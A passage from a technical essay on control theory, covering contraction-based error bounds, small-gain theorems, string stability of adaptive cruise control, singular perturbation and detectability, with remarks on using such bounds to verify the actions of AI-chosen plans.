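Pfrommer and colleagues' definition disturbs only one of the two runs, as in a comparison of a model with reality. It also includes the *policy*, the rule by which a controller chooses its inputs. If an AI system chooses its actions by looking at the real state, the real system and the model receive different inputs as soon as they differ. The function $f$ must then describe the plant and the policy together, and this combination must contract.

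Pfrommer and colleagues also prove a link to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards. Under mild conditions, their form of incremental ISS with suitable rates holds if and only if, for every reward function in a rich enough family, a slight change in the starting state or first action changes the total future reward only slightly.

### The robustness bound

For contracting systems, the comparison functions are explicit. Let $y$ follow the model, $\dot{y} = f(y,t)$, and let $x$ follow the real system, $\dot{x} = f(x,t) + d$, with $\|d\| \le D$ at all times. Suppose the model contracts at rate $\alpha$ in a metric $M$ that stays between $\underline{m}I$ and $\overline{m}I$.

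The proof in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* again joins the two states by a curve, with points labelled by $\mu$ from 0 at the model's end to 1 at the real end. Each point moves according to $f$ plus $\mu d$, so the push rises evenly from nothing at one end to the full model error at the other. Contraction shortens the curve at rate $\alpha$. The uneven push stretches it, by at most the length of $d$ in the metric, which is no more than $\sqrt{\overline{m}}\,D$ per unit of time. The curve's length $L$ therefore satisfies

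$$\dot{L} \le -\alpha L + \sqrt{\overline{m}}\,D.$$

Multiplying by $e^{\alpha t}$ turns this into $\frac{d}{dt}(e^{\alpha t}L) \le \sqrt{\overline{m}}\,D\,e^{\alpha t}$, and integrating gives

$$L(t) \le e^{-\alpha t}L(0) + \frac{\sqrt{\overline{m}}\,D}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right).$$

To return to ordinary distance, note that $L(0)$ is at most $\sqrt{\overline{m}}$ times the initial gap if the curve starts out straight, and that the gap at time $t$ is at most $L(t)/\sqrt{\underline{m}}$. So

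$$\|x(t)-y(t)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\left[e^{-\alpha t}\|x(0)-y(0)\| + \frac{D}{\alpha}\left(1-e^{-\alpha t}\right)\right].$$

The ratio $\overline{m}/\underline{m}$ is the *condition number* of the metric. Once the first term has decayed, the gap is at most $D/\alpha$ times the square root of the condition number, however long the system runs. Halving the model error halves this limit, as does doubling the contraction rate in the same metric. For systems that move in steps, $D/(1-a)$ replaces $D/\alpha$. For the cooled tank, this gives $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$ degrees.

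Now let $D = 0.01$ and apply the bound to the two systems from the previous section. The scalar system $\dot{x} = -x + 0.5\sin x$ contracts at rate 0.5 in the ordinary metric, so the bound is $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. A constant push of 0.01 moves the system's resting point to almost exactly 0.02, so the bound is essentially tight.

In the matrix system, the second variable feeds the first with a factor of 4. Dividing the first coordinate by 8 gave a rate of 0.75 and a condition number of 64, so the limit for a disturbance of size 0.01 is $8 \times 0.01/0.75 \approx 0.107$. A constant disturbance $d$ of that size actually causes a shift of $-A^{-1}d$, which is about 0.042 in the worst direction. For linear systems, *Stability and stabilization* gives a gain equal to the integral of $\|e^{tA}\|$ over all time. Here that gain limits the effect of all disturbances of size 0.01, including those that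 vary over time, to 0.044.

Much of the excess comes from the choice of metric.

| System and metric | Rate | Square root of condition number | Bound | Worst constant disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, ordinary distance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Matrix, first coordinate divided by 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| Matrix, divided by 8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.107 | 0.042 |
| Matrix, divided by 80 | 0.975 | 80 | 0.821 | 0.042 |

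The metric with the fastest rate gives by far the worst bound. Dividing by 4 gives the best bound of any rescaling of this kind, even though its rate is the slowest of the three.

Knowing where the error enters also tightens the bound. If the model is wrong only about the first variable, the division by 8 also shrinks the error's length in the metric, and the bound drops from 0.107 to 0.013. An engineer can also follow the error along the chain. The second variable contracts at rate 1 on its own, so an error of 0.01 moves it by at most 0.01. The first variable then receives four times that amount, plus its own error of up to 0.01, and moves by at most 0.05. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* has a general theorem for such chains, but the theorem does not cover loops, in which the first variable would also feed the second and the error could circulate.

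A large but brief model error has less effect than the bound $D/\alpha$ allows. In the scalar system, an error of 1 that lasts for 0.05 units of time can open a gap of at most 0.05, because the gap cannot exceed the error's size times its duration. The gap then shrinks at rate 0.5. With $D$ set to the maximum error of 1, $D/\alpha$ gives a limit of 2.

### Growth before decay

The square root of the condition number also multiplies the initial gap, and in some systems this reflects something real. Change the 4 in the matrix system to 100:

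$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are still $-1$ and all trajectories still converge. But if two copies initially differ by 1 in the second variable alone, their gap at time $t$ is $(100te^{-t},\,e^{-t})$. The gap's length is about 37 at $t = 1$ and returns to its original value only at $t \approx 6.5$.

Suppose the first variable is the temperature in degrees and the second is the concentration of a reactant in per cent. A sensor misreads the initial concentration by 0.02 percentage points, and the safety proof leaves a margin of half a degree. One unit of time later, the real temperature differs from the predicted one by 0.74 degrees. The real temperature could cross the safety limit and come back, and a verifier that compared only the final states would not detect it.

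In the metric that divides the first coordinate by 100, the distance between the two copies shrinks at rate 0.5 from the start. But the reactor's limit is in degrees, and converting back to degrees multiplies the bound by 100. For the misread sensor, the resulting bound is conservative, allowing an initial gap of up to 2 degrees, nearly three times the true peak. The system also amplifies persistent errors, so a constant error of 0.01 in the second variable's equation eventually shifts the temperature by 1 degree.

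### Random disturbances

Engineers often describe unmodelled detail as noise. The usual mathematical model of noise is white noise, which has no largest value, so no bound $D$ exists and the guarantee has to be about averages or probabilities.

Pham, Tabareau and Slotine (2009), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*, consider two copies of a contracting system with independent noise. If $C$ is an upper limit on the noise's variance per unit of time and the system contracts at rate $\alpha$ in the ordinary metric, then

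$$\mathbb{E}\|x(t)-y(t)\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\alpha} + e^{-2\alpha t}\,\mathbb{E}\|x(0)-y(0)\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the ways the noise might turn out. The gap does not close completely, because the noise goes on pushing the copies apart however near they are. For the scalar system with $C = 0.0001$, the mean squared gap settles at or below 0.0002, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.014. If only the real system is noisy and the model is not, the same calculation halves the mean square and gives a typical gap of 0.01.

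An average of this kind gives only a weak bound on the probability of rare events. The chance that the noisy system is 0.1 or more from the noise-free model at a given moment is at most $0.0001/0.1^2$, or 1%. Over an unlimited time, even a very unlikely deviation will happen, so guarantees for noisy systems usually cover only a finite period.

Noise can also bring trajectories together when both copies receive the same noise. *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (Koo, Lee and Shim, 2026) studies $\dot{x} = -x^3 + x$, the earlier example with $u = 1$, whose runs ended at 1 and $-1$. It adds white noise of unit strength and proves that the average distance between the copies shrinks at rate 1/4. The metric used multiplies distances near zero by up to 3.5 and hardly changes those far away. Gaps near zero still stretch, but the noise carries both states out of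 that region to places where the metric gives the same gap less weight. At zero, the stretching contributes a rate of $+1$ and the noise $-1.25$.

A constant model error $\delta$ in one copy adds at most $14|\delta|$ to the average distance between the copies, so an error of 0.01 adds at most 0.14. Without noise, even an error of 0.001 could leave the copies a distance of 1 apart.

Resting a safety case on this result would be rash. A simulator that draws its own random numbers does not share the real system's noise. The average gap between the two copies, measured in ordinary distance, rises before it falls. In simulations with larger errors, Koo and colleagues saw the copies briefly lose synchrony long after they had synchronised. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound still allows a 28% chance that the copies are more than 0.5 apart at a given moment.

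### From error radius to safety margin

Suppose one of these bounds shows that the real state always stays within a distance $r$ of the model's. The verifier removes from the safe set every state closer than $r$ to its edge. If the verifier can prove that the model stays inside the remaining set, the real state must stay inside the original one. For example, if $r$ is 0.5 degrees, a proof that the modelled tank stays below 79.5 degrees shows that the real tank stays below 80.

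*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) calls this set erosion and proves a version for noisy systems, in which the radius $r_{\delta,t}$ depends on the time $t$ and the permitted chance of failure $\delta$. If the noise-free model stays in the eroded set until time $T$, the noisy system stays in the original set until then with probability at least $1-\delta$. The verifier examines only the noise-free model, because the radius accounts for the randomness. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) applies the same idea to nonlinear systems.

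*Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (2026) tests it on a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft that must fly between obstacles to a goal. For a guarantee of 99.99%, the radius was at most 0.54. The planner enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by that amount, and none of 10,000 simulated flights ended in a collision.

That is encouraging, but it cannot confirm the 99.99%. If one flight in 10,000 crashed on average, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no crashes in 10,000 flights. The figure has to come from the theorem, which depends on a contraction rate that was estimated here by sampling. If the samples missed a region of slower contraction, the true radius would be larger.

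A large radius can also make a safe system impossible to certify. An obstacle on each side of a gap one unit wide, enlarged by 0.54, closes the gap completely, and the planner has to find another route or give up. In the matrix system, the difference between 0.107 and 0.042 is safe space that the proof cannot use. (A verifier can sometimes avoid the radius altogether by showing that no disturbance up to size $D$ can push the state out of a set, whether or not trajectories converge.)

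### The error bound has to hold wherever the system can go

All the results so far depend on $D$, which *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* defines as the largest size of $d(x,t)$ over all states and times. Requiring $D$ to be finite is a very strong condition, and many ordinary models do not meet it.

Suppose an engineer replaces the scalar system $\dot{x} = -x + 0.5\sin x$ with its linear approximation, $\dot{x} = -0.5x$. The model error is $0.5(\sin x - x)$. Its magnitude is less than 0.01 when $x$ is within 0.49 of zero, but it reaches 1.43 at $x = 3$. It grows without limit as $x$ moves further from zero, so $D$ is infinite over all states.

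The proof uses $d$ only at states that the real system visits. Suppose the model and the real system start together, the model contracts at rate 0.5, and its trajectory stays within 0.47 of zero. While the real state is within 0.49 of zero, the error is below 0.01, so the gap is below 0.02. To get beyond 0.49, the real state would first have to be 0.02 from the model's. This is impossible while the error is that small, so the real state stays within 0.49 of zero. An engineer therefore needs to bound the error only in a region that contains the model's trajectory with a margin of $r$ on every side, provided that the model also contracts there.

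Both systems now receive an input $u$, which adds to the rate of change, and a planner must choose it so that $x$ settles above 2.5. The planner holds $u$ at 1.5 because the linear model predicts that $x$ will then settle at 3, comfortably above the requirement. The real system settles at 1.96, so the prediction is off by 1.04. Every test within 0.49 of zero would have confirmed an error below 0.01 and a radius of 0.02, but the planner took the system outside that range, where nobody had tested it.

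A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome is likely to pick a plan that the model overrates. For example, 1,000 plans might all give the same yield in reality, while a model's predictions of that yield have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1%. The plan with the highest predicted yield will then look 3.2% better than it is, on average. With a million plans, it will look 4.9% better. Checks on randomly chosen plans would correctly find typical errors of about 1%, but that figure understates the expected error for the plan the planner picks.

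Real model errors are rarely so simple. If the tank's model omits a side reaction that consumes product and releases heat at high concentrations, it will overestimate the yield and underestimate the temperature there. A planner that maximises predicted yield will then tend to choose those concentrations. If the error there is 0.2 degrees a minute instead of 0.001, the cooled tank's gap can reach 2 degrees instead of 0.01, four times the half-degree margin. The contraction is just as strong, but the error used in the formula came from states other than those the planner chose.

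Learned models make this harder because training normally reduces the average error on the training data, which can be low even when the error is huge in a few places. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* treats a neural network's error as a disturbance and obtains a final gap proportional to the maximum error. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI system whose actions need verifying may be a powerful planner, so a value of $D$ measured during ordinary operation would be weak evidence.

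One remedy is to make the region of known error part of the specification. The verifier must then prove that the model, widened by $r$, avoids harm and never leaves the region where $D$ has been established. This excludes some plans that would have worked, perhaps including the best ones. Someone must also establish $D$ throughout the region, which sampling alone cannot do without a limit on how sharply the error can change between sampled states.

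## What if the fine detail reacts to the coarse behaviour?

The bound $D/\alpha$ treats the model error as an outside disturbance that does not grow as the real system drifts from the model. This can be wrong in the tank. If the real average temperature is slightly higher than the model predicts, the hot pockets react faster and heat up. They then warm the rest of the tank and move the average further from the prediction. An engineer who measured $D$ while the average matched the prediction would have recorded only the initial disturbance, not the error this feedback adds.

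### Closing the loop

Let $e_c$ be the largest gap so far between the real and predicted coarse variables, and $e_f$ the largest gap so far between the real fine variables and the values that the model takes for granted. Suppose that

$$e_c \le g_1 e_f + d_1, \qquad e_f \le g_2 e_c + d_2.$$

The gain $g_1$ is an upper bound on how strongly an error in the fine variables can disturb the coarse ones, and $g_2$ is the same bound in the other direction. The terms $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors each part would have even if the other behaved exactly as assumed. The gains come from the single-system bound. For example, if the average contracts at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and each extra degree in the pockets raises the average by 0.05 degrees a minute, then $g_1 = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5$.

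Putting the second inequality into the first gives $e_c \le g_1g_2e_c + g_1d_2 + d_1$. If $g_1g_2 < 1$, we can collect the terms in $e_c$:

$$e_c \le \frac{d_1 + g_1 d_2}{1 - g_1 g_2}.$$

The requirement $g_1g_2 < 1$ is the *small-gain condition* for two components. With $d_1 = d_2 = 0.01$, the bound depends heavily on how close $g_1g_2$ is to one.

| Both gains | Product | Estimate if the fine detail did not react | Bound on $e_c$ |
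|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0199 | 1.0 |

In the last row, ignoring the feedback gives a bound that is 50 times too small. When both gains equal 1, the inequality becomes $e_c \le e_c + 0.02$, which every number satisfies, so it gives no bound.

(Collecting the terms works only if $e_c$ is finite, which is why the definition uses the largest gap *so far*. Over any finite stretch of time the gap is finite, unless the state has already run off to infinity. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the stretch, so it holds for good.)

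A linear system can reach these bounds, though it may take a long time. Suppose both parts contract at a rate of 1 per minute on their own, both gains are 0.99, and each part receives a constant push of 0.01 per minute. The gap approaches 1.0 but is only 0.095 after ten minutes, so a short test would make the system look much safer than it is.

The condition depends only on the product of the gains. With $g_1 = 10$ and $g_2 = 0.05$, the coarse error is at most 0.22, even though $g_1$ is far above one. Changing the units of the fine variables changes both gains but not their product.

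### Gains that depend on size

George Zames published the first small-gain theorem in 1966. In that theorem, a component's gain is a single number, the largest ratio of output size to input size. Many nonlinear components have no such number. In the system $\dot{x} = -x^3 + xu$ from the previous section, an input of size $s$ can have a lasting effect of size $\sqrt{s}$. An input of 0.0001 can therefore be magnified a hundredfold, and the magnification grows without limit as the input shrinks.

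In 1994 Jiang, Teel and Praly proved a version for input-to-state stability (ISS) in which each gain is a function. In its simplest form, the condition is that one trip round the loop shrinks a disturbance of any size:

$$\gamma_1(\gamma_2(r)) < r \quad \text{for every } r > 0.$$

The component with $\gamma_1(s) = \sqrt{s}$ can be connected to one with $\gamma_2(s) = s^2/4$. The first magnifies disturbances by a factor that grows without limit as they get smaller, and the second by a factor that grows without limit as they get larger. But a disturbance of size $r$ that passes through the second and then the first is halved, because $\sqrt{r^2/4} = r/2$.

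To compare a model with reality, we need a small-gain theorem for incremental ISS. Ingalls and Sontag derive one with little extra work in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems*. They treat two copies of a system as one larger system, with the difference between the copies as its state and the difference between their inputs as its input. A general small-gain theorem then applies directly. The gains must be incremental, which rules out the $\sqrt{s}$ above, because two runs of that component with the same input can end at $1$ and $-1$.

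Their proof goes round the loop again and again. In slightly simplified form, it starts from an estimate for the gap $y$ between the copies,

$$y(t) \le \max\Big\{\beta\big(y(t_0),\,t-t_0\big),\;\; \gamma\Big(\sup_{t_0 \le s \le t} y(s)\Big),\;\; U\Big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain once round the loop and $U$ is the contribution of the input difference, or of the model error. Let $Y$ be the largest value of $y$ so far. The middle term cannot be what limits $Y$, because that would give $Y \le \gamma(Y) < Y$. So the gap never exceeds the larger of $\beta(y(t_0),0)$ and $U$; call this first bound $Y_0$. Now wait until the $\beta$ term has decayed below $\gamma(Y_0)$. From then on the gap is at most $\gamma(Y_0)$ or $U$, whichever is larger. Restart the clock and repeat. Every pass applies $\gamma$ once more, until the bound is down to $U$. With a loop gain of 0.25, four passes take a bound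 of 1 below 0.01. With a loop gain of 0.98, it takes around 230.

The theorem also covers loops that shrink only gaps larger than some size $r_0$, as might happen with a valve that sticks. Small gaps can then persist, but the guaranteed limit on their size is $3r_0$ if nothing else disturbs the loop.

When the contributions add up, instead of only the largest one counting, $\gamma(r) < r$ is not quite enough. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, give a counterexample:

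$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_2(1-e^{-x_2}) + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + x_1(1-e^{-x_1}) + u.$$

Each gain is $s(1-e^{-s})$, which is less than $s$ for all $s > 0$. But if both states start at 10, a constant input of 0.00045 holds them there. Holding them at 5 takes 0.034, so a smaller input can sustain a larger error. This happens because the shortfall, $se^{-s}$, tends to zero as $s$ grows. The theorem for sums therefore requires the margin $r - \gamma(r)$ to grow without limit as $r$ does.

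### Networks and chains

A chemical plant has many tanks, and their errors can travel round many loops. List the errors of all components in a vector $e$, and let entry $\gamma_{ij}$ of the *gain matrix* $\Gamma$ be the gain from component $j$ to component $i$. With constant gains, the two inequalities become $e \le \Gamma e + d$. Repeated substitution gives

$$e \le (I + \Gamma + \Gamma^2 + \cdots)\,d = (I-\Gamma)^{-1}d.$$

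The term $\Gamma^k d$ contains errors that have crossed $k$ connections. The sum is finite for every $d$ exactly when the *spectral radius* of $\Gamma$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is less than one. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that the whole network is then ISS if every component is. For two components, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{g_1g_2}$, so the condition reduces to the original one, $g_1g_2 < 1$.

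Checking the loops one at a time can miss an instability. For example, suppose three components each have a gain of 0.6 to each of the other two. The two-component loops have gain 0.36 and the loops through all three have gain 0.216, all below 1. But each component is affected by the other two at once, and the spectral radius of the gain matrix is 1.2. In the system $\dot{x}_i = -x_i + 0.6(\text{sum of the other two})$, an equal gap in all three components grows at rate 0.2. With gains of 0.4, the spectral radius is 0.8, and if every $d_i$ is 0.01, no error exceeds 0.05.

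For nonlinear gains, Dashkovskiy and colleagues replace the spectral radius with the condition that $\Gamma(s) \ge s$ fails for every nonzero list of error sizes $s$, again with a margin. In other words, there is no combination of errors in which the components all keep one another's errors up. (A switch has no finite gain at the point where it flips, so networks of switches need thresholds of another kind.)

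In a one-way chain, no component's effect feeds back to it. All the nonzero entries of $\Gamma$ lie below the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are all zero, and a finite chain of ISS components is always ISS, whatever the gains. One-way connections also make large networks easier to analyse. In *Notes on Contraction Theory*, Tabareau and Slotine use a standard algorithm to sort a network into groups whose members can all influence one another, with only one-way connections between groups. If every group contracts and the connections between them are bounded, the network contracts.

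That conclusion can be of almost no practical use, because gains along a chain multiply. With a gain of 1.1 per link, 50 links magnify a disturbance by $1.1^{50} \approx 117$, so an error of 0.01 at one end can become 1.17 at the other. If every component adds its own error of 0.01, the last one can be off by 12.8. This is the same sum as for the reactor with $a = 1.1$, except that position in the chain replaces time.

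Engineers study infinite networks because real networks, such as connected vehicles, can gain or lose members at any time, and a guarantee should not depend on how many there are. A finite chain with gain 1.1 per link has spectral radius 0, but an infinite one has spectral radius 1.1, and no single bound covers all its components. Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück (2020), in *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections*, point out that conditions that are sufficient for finite networks may not be for infinite ones, even when all gains are constant. For constant gains, a spectral radius below one is still enough, but we must calculate it for the whole infinite network, not for each part separately. For example, a network could consist of infinitely many separate pairs of components, with both gains in the $n$th pair equal to $1 - 1/n$. Every pair satisfies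 the small-gain condition, but the errors can reach $0.01n$, so no single bound holds for all pairs.

### Lines of cars

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front by automatically speeding up and braking. A line of such cars is a one-way chain. Traffic engineers call the line *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule. To the recorded speeds they fitted a simple rule, in which the car's acceleration is

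$$k_1(\text{gap} - \eta - t_h v) + k_2(\text{speed of the car in front} - v),$$

with a delay in sensing the car in front. Here $v$ is the car's own speed, $\eta$ the gap at standstill and $t_h$ the time gap it tries to keep. All seven models proved string unstable at both their closest and their longest following settings.

The review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a general test for string stability. For this rule without the delay, the test reduces to $k_1t_h^2 + 2k_2t_h \ge 2$. The fitted values put the left side between 0.3 and 0.9 in all fourteen cases, well below the required 2. Yet without the delay, each car on its own would settle behind a leader at constant speed for any positive $k_1$, $k_2$ and $t_h$.

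Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars, at their closest setting, behind a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, until the 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph and the last car fell below the minimum speed of its cruise control, so the driver had to take over. The average gain was about 1.23 per car. The fitted rule, with its delay of almost a second, has a worst-case gain of about 1.28, for speed swings that repeat about every 36 seconds. With a single follower, the 6 mph slowdown would have grown to only 7 or 8 mph and caused little concern.

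Simulation with the fitted rule predicted a final disturbance of 21 mph, so the model somewhat underestimated the disturbance. The direct test covered only one model of car, but other tests support its result. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that the systems now on sale are not string stable, because manufacturers favour a comfortable ride over a quick response. When Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven assisted cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads, lines of more than three or four became too unstable, according to the review.

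Newer cars can have a more basic fault. For *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) drove three recent models about 3,000 km in Germany in November 2023. One never settled to a steady speed behind a leader at constant speed. Its speed swung by about 0.9 metres per second either way every 27 seconds, so the chain argument fails at its first step. The oscillation changed that car's fuel use by about 1%. In simulated lines of 20 cars, a leader that oscillated this way more than doubled the typical acceleration.

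Electric cars may do better than combustion cars. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, a January 2026 study, compares the two in an open cruise-control dataset and finds that the electric cars' speeds vary less. But a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable in an earlier test that the review describes, so an electric motor alone does not ensure string stability.

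It is less clear whether human drivers are any better. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that a line of 25 human drivers damped disturbances that a line of cruise-controlled cars turned into six stop-and-go waves. They suggest that people leave disproportionately more room at higher speeds, which absorbs small changes. However, they compared real drivers with simulated automated cars, and earlier experiments found that human drivers amplify disturbances. In a well-known 2008 experiment, 22 drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

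Engineers can reduce the gain of each link by lengthening the time gap between cars, which means fewer cars per kilometre, or by having the cars exchange data by radio. In one test from the review, four cars amplified disturbances when they relied on their own sensors, but damped them when they also exchanged data.

### When the fine detail is fast

Feedback from the fine variables can also stay under control without small gains if these variables settle much faster than the coarse ones change. The model can then include the fine variables' reaction without tracking them.

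Suppose that for any fixed $x$, the fine variable $z$ contracts at rate $\lambda$ towards a value $h(x)$. The coarse model uses $h(x)$ in place of $z$, so its rule is $f(x) = F(x,h(x))$. It assumes that the pockets have already settled at the temperature they would reach if the average stood still. In reality they lag behind by $w = z - h(x)$. If $x$ moves no faster than $V$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of $x$, the target moves no faster than $LV$. The single-system bound then limits the lag, once the initial difference has died away, to

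$$|w| \le \frac{LV}{\lambda}.$$

If each unit of lag changes the coarse rate by at most $K$, the model error is at most $KLV/\lambda$. And if the coarse model contracts at rate $\alpha$, the coarse gap ends up no larger than

$$\frac{KLV}{\alpha\lambda}.$$

Suppose the tank's average temperature changes by at most 0.2 degrees a minute, the pockets settle at a rate of 30 per minute, and each degree of change in the average shifts their settled temperature by 1.5 degrees. The pockets then lag behind their settled temperature by at most 0.01 degrees. If each degree of lag alters the average by 0.05 degrees a minute, and the coarse model contracts at a rate of 0.1 per minute, the average stays within 0.005 degrees of the prediction in the long run. Doubling the rate at which the pockets settle halves this bound.

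The lag also affects how fast $x$ moves, creating another loop with gain $KL/\lambda$. The argument holds if $\lambda$ is greater than $KL$, here 0.075 per minute. A gain that might otherwise be hard to control becomes small because the fine variables are fast. Control theorists call this *singular perturbation*. Many classical results on it require the speed ratio to be "small enough", with no figure given. Del Vecchio and Slotine (2013), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Singularly Perturbed Systems*, used contraction to derive explicit bounds proportional to the ratio.

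The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon used a building to illustrate complex systems that he called *nearly decomposable*. The building has thin partitions inside each room and thick walls between rooms, so temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Predicting the slow changes takes little more than the average temperature of each room. Bousquet and Slotine (2015) quantify this idea in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*. If the separate parts contract, and are faster than the whole by more than a critical ratio, the whole behaves approximately like a stable sum of its parts.

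Fast fine detail keeps errors small only if the coarse model contracts with the feedback included. In $\dot{x} = -x + 2z$, where $z$ settles at $x$, the coarse model is $\dot{x} = x$, and its errors grow however fast $z$ settles. Some systems also have no gap between fast and slow parts, such as a turbulent fluid, where eddies come in every size from the width of the tank down to a fraction of a millimetre.

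### Sign and timing

If we change one sign in the last example, to $\dot{x} = -x - 2z$, the gains stay the same size and still multiply to 2, so the small-gain condition fails. But the coarse model is now $\dot{x} = -3x$, which contracts faster than it would without feedback.

A gain measures only size, so the small-gain condition cannot distinguish feedback that reinforces an error from feedback that opposes it. It is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Two components that oppose each other's errors show how much it can miss:

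$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 - kx_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + kx_1.$$

For a gap $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ between two copies, the squared length changes at the rate

$$2\delta_1(-\delta_1 - k\delta_2) + 2\delta_2(-\delta_2 + k\delta_1) = -2(\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2).$$

The terms in $k$ cancel, and the system contracts at rate 1 for every $k$. At $k = 10$ the loop gain is 100, and a constant model error of 0.01 in each equation moves the state by only 0.0014, a tenth as far as it would without the coupling. Tabareau and Slotine prove a general version of this result for contracting systems whose connections match in this way. With a plus sign in both equations, the same system diverges when $k$ exceeds 1.

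The condition can't be relaxed if an engineer knows only the gains. For any matrix of constant gains with a spectral radius above one, the linear system $\dot{x}_i = -x_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}x_j$ has exactly those gains and diverges. *Small Gain Theorems for General Networks of Heterogeneous Infinite-Dimensional Systems* (Mironchenko, 2019) shows that the condition is also tight for a much wider class of systems, as long as the contributions combine by addition.

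An engineer can safely rely on the sign of the feedback only if they also know its timing. The equation $\dot{x}(t) = -x(t) - 10x(t-\tau)$ describes strong feedback that opposes errors after a delay $\tau$. Without the delay, gaps shrink at rate 11. With a delay of more than 0.17 units of time, the correction arrives so late that it reinforces the next swing, and the oscillations grow. If the feedback gain were less than 1 instead of 10, the system would be stable for every delay, whether the feedback opposed errors or reinforced them.

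The small-gain condition requires only an upper bound on how strongly the hot pockets respond to the average. Someone who has left the pockets out of a model may be able to find that bound, but is unlikely to know how quickly they respond or to always know in which direction.

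## Does a bound on the coarse variables also bound the fine ones?

The small-gain calculation assumed that the fine error is at most $g_2e_c + d_2$, so a bound on the coarse error also gave a bound on the fine one. That assumption can fail even when the coarse model is perfect. Let a coarse variable $x$ and a fine variable $z$ follow

$$\dot{x} = -x, \qquad \dot{z} = 0.1z.$$

The fine variable $z$ does not affect the coarse variable $x$, so a model that contains only $\dot{x} = -x$ has no model error and contracts at rate 1. But $z$ grows as $e^{0.1t}$. It goes from 0.001 to 1 in $\ln(1000)/0.1 \approx 69$ units of time, and from 1 to 1,000 in another 69.

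Suppose a microbe contaminates a fermentation tank and multiplies at a rate of 0.1 per hour, while temperature differences fade at a rate of 1 per hour. In under three days the microbe population grows a thousandfold and spoils the batch, while the average temperature follows the prediction throughout. Control theorists call the microbe's growth a *hidden unstable mode*, where a mode is a pattern of change that grows or shrinks at its own rate. Analysing the coarse model cannot reveal this mode, because $\dot{x} = -x$ would be just as accurate if the microbe were dying out.

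### Incremental detectability

Now suppose the microbe gives off heat, so that $\dot{x} = -x + z$, with $\dot{z} = 0.1z$ as before. Let $\delta_x$ and $\delta_z$ be the gaps between two copies of this system. The combination $\delta_z - 1.1\delta_x$ changes at the rate

$$0.1\delta_z - 1.1(-\delta_x + \delta_z) = -(\delta_z - 1.1\delta_x),$$

so it shrinks as $e^{-t}$, and therefore

$$|\delta_z(t)| \le e^{-t}\,|\delta_z(0) - 1.1\delta_x(0)| + 1.1\,|\delta_x(t)|.$$

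The microbe still multiplies, but its growth can now be detected from the temperature. If the coarse gap stays below 0.01, the fine gap must end up below about 0.011.

In 1997 Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang defined a general property of this kind, *incremental input/output-to-state stability* (incremental IOSS), also known as nonlinear detectability. Write $q = (x,z)$ for the full state, and mark a second run of the same system with a tilde. The system has the property if, for all pairs of starts and inputs,

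$$|q(t)-\tilde q(t)| \le \beta\big(|q(0)-\tilde q(0)|,\,t\big) + \gamma_u\Big(\sup_{s\le t}|u(s)-\tilde u(s)|\Big) + \gamma_x\Big(\sup_{s\le t}|x(s)-\tilde x(s)|\Big).$$

The first term is the effect of the initial difference between the two runs, which fades over time. The second covers differences in their inputs, including disturbances. With these two terms alone, the property would be incremental ISS. The third term lets the full states stay apart, or even move further apart, as long as the *outputs* do too. The outputs are whatever an observer can measure, here the coarse variables. If two runs have the same inputs and their coarse variables never differ by more than $r$, their full states end up within $\gamma_x(r)$ of each other, so a bound on the coarse variables gives a bound on the fine ones. The first example violates the inequality, because runs that start with $z = 0$ and $z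 = 0.001$ can have identical coarse variables while their fine variables separate without limit.

A coarse model has no fine variables to compare with the real ones, so an engineer needs a reference run of the full system that is known to be harmless and whose coarse variables stay close to the model's. If the coarse variables of the real and reference runs both stay within $r$ of the model's, they are within $2r$ of each other, and the real fine variables end up within $\gamma_x(2r)$ of harmless values.

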